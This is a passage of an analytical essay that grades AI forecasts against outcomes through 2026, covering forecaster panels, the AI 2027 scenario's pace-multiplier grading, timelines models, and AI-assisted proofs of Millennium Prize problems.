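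Results on the five questions in the table are also correlated, because one better model can raise all of them. If the errors have an average correlation of 0.5, the five questions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

They also come mostly from the areas where AI moved fastest. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on politics, the economy and culture. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, which fits this view. Todd does mention one broader question, on which he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, though this was close to forecasting "no change".

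"Almost everyone" is also slightly too strong for the benchmarks. The median AI Digest forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, even though respondents made it months before Todd joined the panel and forecast 32% for the end of 2026. People who already expected fast progress did well on that question, but even they badly underestimated revenue.

Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the panel's experts did, as they had in the 2022 tournament. The comparison is fair because both groups answered the same questions. But by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected longer time horizons than the experts did and slightly earlier AGI, so the ranking may not hold next time. For AI researchers in general, Todd relies on a December 2024 survey question about mathematics, so it's unclear how well they would have forecast revenue or programming.

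The company leaders were not on the panel. Todd judges them by public statements on subjects they chose, and suggests that their "six months" usually meant six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, is harsher. By September 2026 it had graded three dated predictions by company leaders, and all three had missed: Dario Amodei's on AI-written code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two verdicts are partly compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late misses its deadline but can still satisfy Todd's rule. The website also looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Todd's rule would be of little help with distant dates, because the same threefold delay would allow a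 five-year forecast to take 15 years.

### AI systems as forecasters

On ordinary short-range questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the people had worked largely alone, and that the AI systems might be copying market prices. Metaculus avoids the first two problems by using a current team of professionals who can discuss the questions. Wilson reports that their lead over the best AI team fell from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.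 Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI also won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. It is less clear how well these systems handle the questions that matter most for long-range AI forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among the types that still need testing. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes an AI ensemble's forecasts of catastrophic risks, described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

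## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

A scenario joins many forecasts into a single story, whereas a forecasting panel answers its questions one at a time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. The group said its goal was "predictive accuracy", and gave checkable dates and figures for benchmark scores, revenue, valuations and computing power.

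The AI 2027 group considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but its members' median forecasts were later. Many readers mistakenly thought the group expected superintelligence in 2027. The scenario's dates were earlier than the medians partly because the group wrote the story one period at a time, and repeatedly choosing the most likely next step tends to give early dates. Suppose a project has five steps, each of which most often takes four months but takes six on average, because some delays are long. A story built from the most likely steps ends after 20 months, while the average project takes 30. Real events would then move at two-thirds of the story's speed even if its writers understood every step perfectly.

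### The model behind the dates

A separate timelines forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive: an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. Each run of the calculation used probability distributions to draw the starting horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need and the doubling time. The calculation was repeated many times and allowed for AI speeding up research. The other method estimated when AI would master the research problems in RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

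The model predicted December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a later median of 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal attacked the model's equations. The main target was a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, then n doublings take

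50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take 33 months, 20 take 44, and infinitely many take 50, so the date depends very little on how capable AI is at the start. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter requires ten more doublings. Going from 10 doublings to 20 adds 11 months, compared with 50 months at a steady pace.

Defenders of the accelerating curve reasonably argue that people can work on tasks of almost any length, so if AI is ever to match them, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady exponential. But this doesn't justify the 10% or show that the acceleration had already begun in 2025. The AI Futures Project now accepts that disagreement about the curve can lead to vastly different dates.

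### The pace multiplier

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) grades the scenario's first nine months using a pace multiplier, the measured speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

Once reality has reached a predicted level, one can divide the time the scenario predicted by the time it actually took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI got there in October. Counting from early April, the scenario predicted roughly two and a half months and OpenAI took about six, which gives a ratio of about 0.4. The authors' own figure was 0.44.

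When progress has fallen short of a prediction, one can instead compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. In the scenario, AI's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. AI therefore gained 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, which gives a multiplier of 0.19 if we treat progress as linear.

| Measure | Result | Multiplier |
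|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, against a forecast of 85% | 0.19, by the calculation above |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion about four months late | 0.44 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on the curve used for comparison | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Computing power | Mostly on schedule | About 1 |
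| AI's speed-up of software research | Far below the forecast | 0.17 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% comes from averaging across categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

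The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven averaged 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce a mean of 0.75. Treating computing power as one of five equal categories, with the other four at 0.53, would lower the overall figure to 0.62. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they are more sure how much computing power companies will have than how capable a given amount of it will make AI. This is a sensible reason, though averaging by category gave them a lower grade than weighting all 15 predictions equally.

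### Stretching the calendar

The authors used the multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027, so it begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the predicted pace, these intervals become 21/0.65 = 32 months and 33/0.65 = 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

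| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Averaging categories instead of taking the median prediction moves the predicted end of the takeoff by about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

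Stretching the calendar assumes that the multiplier stays the same, which is a strong assumption here. In the scenario, progress is fast in 2027 because AI does most of the research, and nothing in 2025 tested whether AI could do that. Someone who expected automation to stall on tasks that require judgement could have made the same predictions for 2025. The grade is therefore much better evidence about the first half of the scenario than about the second.

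A multiplier below 1 also doesn't mean that progress was slower than the authors expected. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030, which amounts to about 37% of the scenario's pace. By this measure, a pace of 65% was faster than he had forecast.

### Disputes about the grade

Time horizon has two multipliers because the first published graph mistakenly showed a curve that didn't match the authors' model. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The 1.04 is the better test of the model, but readers in April 2025 saw the mistaken curve, so a grader who judges forecasts as published should use 0.66.

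The 0.17 for AI's effect on research has a different problem. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. In replies to readers, it said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because AI's help had grown a good deal over the year.

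As an invented example, suppose the scenario predicted that AI would speed up research by 10% in April and 22% in December, but the best later estimates are 3% and 12%. Measured from the original 10%, the speedup rose by 2 of the predicted 12 percentage points, or 17%. Measured from the revised 3%, it rose by 9 of the 12, or 75%. The 75% figure is the relevant one for predicting the growth rate, but for predicting when AI will reach a certain level, the lower starting point is a real delay and should count.

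The authors also graded their own predictions. They chose the measures and weights, and decided which qualitative predictions had come true. For instance, they judged AI's ability to help with biological weapons to be "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader objected that the higher levels were precautions. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Another reader pointed out that the public was getting new models about a month after the companies had them, a much shorter delay than the story suggested. One of the authors agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it.

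Outside graders have not been harsher, though. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. These developments took six months instead of five, or 83% of the predicted pace, but they were the easiest predictions to check.

An independent tracker run from Hamburg covers 53 predictions. About a year after the scenario appeared, it showed:

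| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows make up 51% of the list, 61% of the predictions that can be tested, and 87% of the testable predictions not rated "emerging". These percentages don't measure pace, because a prediction that came true a month late and one that came true a year early can both count as confirmed. The tracker's author thinks that AI's risks are arriving ahead of schedule while most of its capabilities are late. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before an AI does so in the story. But the tracker lists only four predictions as behind, so this pattern must depend partly on how its author reads the "emerging" ones. The author also uses the AI Futures Project's own grading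 as a reference point, so the tracker's broad agreement with that grading only weakly confirms it.

### The August regrade

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of the change came from new data, such as fast revenue growth, but the group had also removed its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025 from the grading.

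Removing old predictions can change a grade a lot. If four predictions have multipliers of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, their average is 0.7. Without the 0.2, it is 0.87. A forecaster who wants to know the current pace should give more weight to recent data, which is a reason to remove old predictions. But someone who wants to know how good the original forecast was should keep every prediction that has come due. The predictions the group removed included its forecasts of computing power, which had mostly been accurate, so the change needn't have been self-serving. The change would still be more convincing if the group had fixed the rule before seeing the results.

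The largest error was about public opinion. The scenario predicted that Americans would become more concerned about AI, but the survey the group had chosen showed no increase. One author later suggested that they should perhaps have left this measure out, because public awareness doesn't affect the pace of AI progress. That is a good argument about timelines, but it too came after the result. Some of the story's events for mid-2026 also did not happen. In particular, China had not merged its leading AI projects into one national effort.

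### Three ways to date an automated coder

The group had replaced its original model on 31 December 2025, according to the dates on the AI Futures Project's posts. The new AI Futures Model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At first the model relied on METR's time horizon to predict this point, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. In August 2026 the group therefore added two more anchors, which are measurements that can be extrapolated to a level that implies an automated coder. The new anchors are the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the leading company's revenue.

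The simplest version of the speed-up anchor assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. If the speed-up is u today, an automated coder needs U, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)] months

In August, Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. That requires log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings, which take about 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

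| Change | Wait in months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's speed-up is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Today's speed-up is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The speed-up needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The anchor's main advantage is that a large error in the last row, the speed-up from an automated coder, would shift the forecast by only a few months. This matters because nobody knows exactly what that speed-up would be.

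Today's speed-up matters much more, and the evidence for it is poor. The value of 1.04, which is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound, comes from METR's attempt to repeat its developer trial. METR (2026) considers that result unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who used several agents at once. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

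Code output is also an ambiguous measure of how much AI speeds up coding. METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in output would imply. If researchers can't replace other work with more code, they will spend less time coding, so AI must be making coding at least 23 times faster. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend almost twice as much time coding, and AI need only make it about four times faster.

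Surveys may be more useful for estimating the doubling time. If staff always overstate the gain by the same factor, comparing two surveys cancels the error, but this fails if people exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months after hearing other researchers' views.

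The revenue anchor is based on the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on an index of AI capability, or about a year's progress. The group doubted that growth would stay that fast and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the main AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. Revenue is easy to measure, but the level that would indicate an automated coder is a guess, and an error of a factor of ten would move the forecast date by 14 to 17 months at the assumed growth rates. Revenue can also rise because a company sells more of its computing power to customers, without its AI becoming more capable.

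### Whether agreement among the anchors is evidence

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave almost the same date. He found this striking because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and it made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since the three thresholds are different kinds of guess, but the anchors are far from independent. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that its members could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three also use the same forecast of how fast AI's underlying capability will grow, so an error in that forecast moves every date in the same direction. The measurements are related too, because a better coding model lengthens the time horizon, speeds up programmers and brings in revenue.

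If the errors of three anchors have a correlation of 0.8, the anchors together provide about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Averaging them would reduce the typical error by only 7%, compared with 42% if they were independent. Kokotajlo also counted the scenario's pace multiplier as a fourth method that agreed. That multiplier is partly an average of time horizon, research speed-up and revenue, so it adds even less information.

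### How the dates moved

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. Over 2025 they moved them later, mainly because AI seemed to be helping researchers less than the authors had assumed. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The Irish Examiner was among the outlets that reported the delay, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

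Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months. So perhaps a third to a half of his 18-month change came from the lower requirement, and the rest from faster measured progress.

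The August update barely changed the dates, but from then on the forecasts explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them harder to score, because a late milestone won't count against the forecast if governments or companies slow AI down.

### The November surprise

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

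Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold AI speed-up, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The scenario reaches that speed-up five months later, in spring 2027, which implies a pace of about 1.3 for AI's effect on research. The same measure scored 0.17 in February.

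Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace would be a bigger change than it sounds:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
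3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. This raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up for coding, which would have grown to only about 2.5 by November at his doubling time. With 10 in place of 2.5, his formula gives a wait of about five months. The comparison is loose because Cotra's figure covers all research work, but it shows how much a new measurement of this input can change the forecast date.

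It is less clear how much METR's finding should change anyone's mind. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the estimate is 1.4, the speed-up caused by AI would be only about 1.3.

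Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To raise that 4% to 50%, someone who trusted the model would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. The public part of METR's evidence doesn't look that strong. The group's better argument is that the model was wrong. If so, the close agreement among its anchors in August should not have been reassuring. One of the group's new calculations keeps only the model runs that match the 1.7, and gives a median of February 2027. But those few runs come from a model the group no longer trusts, and the calculation assumes the speed-up was 1.7, which is an uncertain estimate.

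A different comparison puts AI well behind the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 114 times as long as Google's. Most of this is the gap between benchmarks and real work, since horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were already 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario's horizons are about three times as long as the METR extrapolation, which puts AI five or six months behind schedule at the recent pace. Another measure put AI about five months ahead of the scenario in the same month.

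The scenario's predictions for 2026 come due at the end of December. One is that the leading company's annualized revenue will reach $55 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them was already close. The time horizon forecast is less likely to come true. In a typical run of the original model at the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December. In a version the authors built with the newer model, it reaches about a year. The best measured horizon in spring was just over three hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 15 hours by the end of December. That would be far below both forecasts, but the pace multiplier would still depend on which one the graders use.

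## Forecasts that AI would solve famous mathematical problems

In autumn 2026, AI settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems and helped a mathematician settle another, and computers checked both proofs. Several forecasts of this event still have no grade, and some may not get one until the 2030s, even though forecasts about mathematics should be easier to grade than a scenario like AI 2027, because a proof is either correct or not.

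### What forecasters expected

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

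Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might finish within a year to 18 months. A doubter cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. Other doubters thought that language models couldn't invent new concepts, or that Olympiad medals were irrelevant because contest problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques.

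Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave only 2% for 2027, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he said that Hassabis's statement influenced him more than anything else, and much of his work was therefore deciding whether to believe it. He also imagined that his forecast had turned out to be wrong and asked how that would have happened. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, since the tools weren't going to get worse.

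Mayland's 40% forecast implies a higher chance that a solution would appear. He believed the Clay Institute would wait two years before accepting a solution, so one had to appear by the end of 2028. If he gave the institute a 70% chance of accepting it in time, he must have thought there was about a 57% chance of a solution by then.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered several differently worded questions. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) had a deadline of July 2025. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had no deadline. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) added conditions about independence and publication.

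| Metaculus question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve one before July 2025? | 1% | 73 | About November 2024 |
| Will AI solve the next one? | 38% | 230 | About November 2025 |
| When will the next one be solved, by anyone? | September 2031 | 61 | About November 2025 |
| When will AI, "operating independently", settle one and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal? | June 2035 | 20 | About November 2025 |
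| When will the Riemann hypothesis be solved? | December 2059 | 21 | About November 2025 |

Some of these groups were too small to give a stable answer. In the first weeks of the question about independent AI, the median was December 2033 at one point, when 14 people had answered, and October 2039 at another.

The median forecast on a separate Metaculus question about the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it had moved to 2035 by mid-November. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

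### Two proofs in ten weeks

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its official version offers four statements to prove, two that smooth flows stay smooth (A and B) and two that they can fail to (C and D). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D, in which a fluid that starts at rest reaches unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

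About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff gave different statements to different groups of agents and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. When some agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, the staff moved others from the remaining Millennium problems and showed them the Euler result. Hassabis had reportedly been talking about this problem, and he missed the date by only about two months, but a rival company found the solution.

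On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean instead of a conventional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted every step. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

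### How the wording decides the answer

Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the answer to the expert panel's question is "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution has been found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is "no".

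Mayland took "solved" to mean that a solution had met all the institute's conditions for the prize, which include publication in a qualifying outlet, the two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. On this reading, the answer is almost certainly "no" for 2027 and could go either way for 2030. OpenAI published on its own website and Alpöge released code, so the two-year wait may not have begun for either proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't plan to hurry, either. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the unhurried evaluation process valuable.

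But the question's rules don't include the two-year wait. They require only a credible report by the institute that someone has found a solution. The institute came close to that in its December statement, where it described the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" as a moment of enormous historic significance. A lenient judge could resolve all three dates "yes" once the specialists had voted. A strict judge would reply that the institute was describing somebody else's announcement, and that it thinks the "required state of rigorous human understanding" is still a long way off.

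This choice would greatly change the scores for 2027. If the answer is "no", the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.0004. If it is "yes", they get 0.81 and 0.96. Mayland's careful reading of the prize rules will have helped his score only if the judges read the question the same way.

The Metaculus question about AI "operating independently" is further from a "yes". Neither proof had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal by early December. That may change, but the independence condition is a more lasting obstacle. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper is, by its own account, the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was even larger. The question may not be settled until another problem is solved with less human guidance.

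The question *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, on the play-money market Manifold, had different rules. Humans could train or direct the AI, and the Clay Institute didn't have to approve the solution. But the question required at least two reputable papers, and the AI had to be credited as the primary solver. The June 2025 deadline passed without a solution. With a later deadline, there would have been a good case for counting the Navier–Stokes proof, but people would have argued over whether Claude or Alpöge was the primary solver in the Riemann proof.

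### Who gets the credit

Live Science reported in September that, according to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI says it began after hearing a rumor, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. The company can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

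Who is right hardly affects the answer to the expert panel's question, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI heavily. If the question were about AI working independently, an idea borrowed from people would be another reason to answer "no".

Credit for older work could matter too. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a Clay Institute rule that lets the institute recognize earlier insights on which a solution crucially depends, and even include the people who had them in the award. theHigherGeometer imagines the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and credits their research program with making the Navier–Stokes result possible. Even then, AI could have "substantially assisted", but a specialist who thought the program was about to succeed anyway might not agree that the result needed AI.

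The Riemann hypothesis raises the same difficulty. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, the five specialists will have to decide whether "could not have been produced without the AI" refers to Alpöge's proof or to any proof.

### The scores so far

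Only the first forecast below has a final score. The other two scores depend on counting a computer-checked proof as a solution, and the score for the 38% forecast also depends on counting AI as the solver.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 1% for AI solving one before July 2025 | No | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Metaculus: 38% for AI solving the next one | Probably yes | 0.38 | 0.97 |
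| Superforecasters: 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | Probably yes | 0.81 | 2.30 |

The superforecasters' 10% comes from a later survey by the same panel, which Williams reports. The Metaculus median of September 2031 for the next solution is harder to grade, because it was five years too late if a checked proof is enough but could still be almost exactly right if the Clay Institute has to accept the proof.

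The most confident forecast came from an AI, Claude. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes, it gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate, 0.05% in 40 days corresponds to a median wait of about 150 years. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.8% for the same window, which is above Claude's 0.5% limit. If the hypothesis is solved in that window, Claude's log score is 7.6, compared with 4.8 for a forecast of 0.8% (lower is better).

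Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about such a short window unless something has happened. Whoever asked probably knew the answer, so this is also a poor test of Claude's calibration.

### How much several surprises can show

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be surprised by one outcome. Several surprises look like stronger evidence of poor calibration, but how strong depends on whether they have a common cause.

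Suppose Ines gives a 10% chance to each of three mathematical breakthroughs this year. She thinks there's an 8% chance that the next AI models will be exceptionally strong. If they are, each breakthrough has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 3% chance. The chance of all three is then 5.8%, whereas it would be only 0.1% if the breakthroughs were independent. Even if Ines's reasoning is exactly right, all three will happen about one time in 17.

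Tom agrees with her about everything except the chance that the models are exceptionally strong, which he puts at 40%. He gives each breakthrough a 38% chance. If one happens, the evidence favors his view over hers by 3.8 to 1. Three independent breakthroughs would favor it by 55 to 1, but these three share a cause, so together they favor it by only 5 to 1, which is not much more than one does alone.

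OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results on a single day in October 2026, but a forecaster who expected none of them made only one mistake. Surprises from different years are better evidence of a bias, because forecasters have had time to learn from the earlier ones. Superforecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability in their 2022 forecasts, and another large miss in the same direction four years later is a fair reason to think they tend to underestimate it. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of elections or energy prices.

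The Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis also moved only earlier, from the 2040s to 2035. A good forecast shouldn't move predictably, so a long run of changes in the same direction would suggest that people were reacting too slowly. But Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the published median was probably later than the date they expected by November.

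### Insight or grind

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that depends on unpredictable insight rather than steady grind. The results of 2026 may mean that large-scale computation has turned this kind of insight into grind. While solving Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). With thousands of attempts running at once, good and bad luck partly average out, and a company can buy more attempts. The October release also suggests that solutions now arrive in bulk.

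The other reading is that the dates were unpredictable. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and Navier–Stokes looked the most promising only after the surprise with the Euler equations. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof describes combining two different ideas, which sounds much more like insight than exhaustive search. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If a mathematician of his standing could suggest 2050 a month before the proof, it's hard to argue that others should have known the year.

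Armstrong and Sotala's advice to use very wide error bars and to consider the problem's age holds up fairly well. A simple way to turn age into a probability is to assume that the present is a random moment in the time the problem stays open. If it has been open for T years, the chance of a solution within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

In 2012 the hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so the rule gives about an 8% chance of a proof within 14 years. The proof came early by that estimate, but not absurdly early.

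Each reading seems right about a different kind of forecast. It now seems possible to extrapolate how many important problems AI will solve next year, though from less than a year of data, but whether it will solve a particular problem still looks unpredictable. The four remaining Millennium problems offer a test. If computation has turned problems that needed insight into problems that need only grind, AI should solve these four one after another as companies spend more on them. If one or two remain unsolved for decades while AI solves hundreds of other problems, the original distinction will still be useful.

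### What the proofs should change

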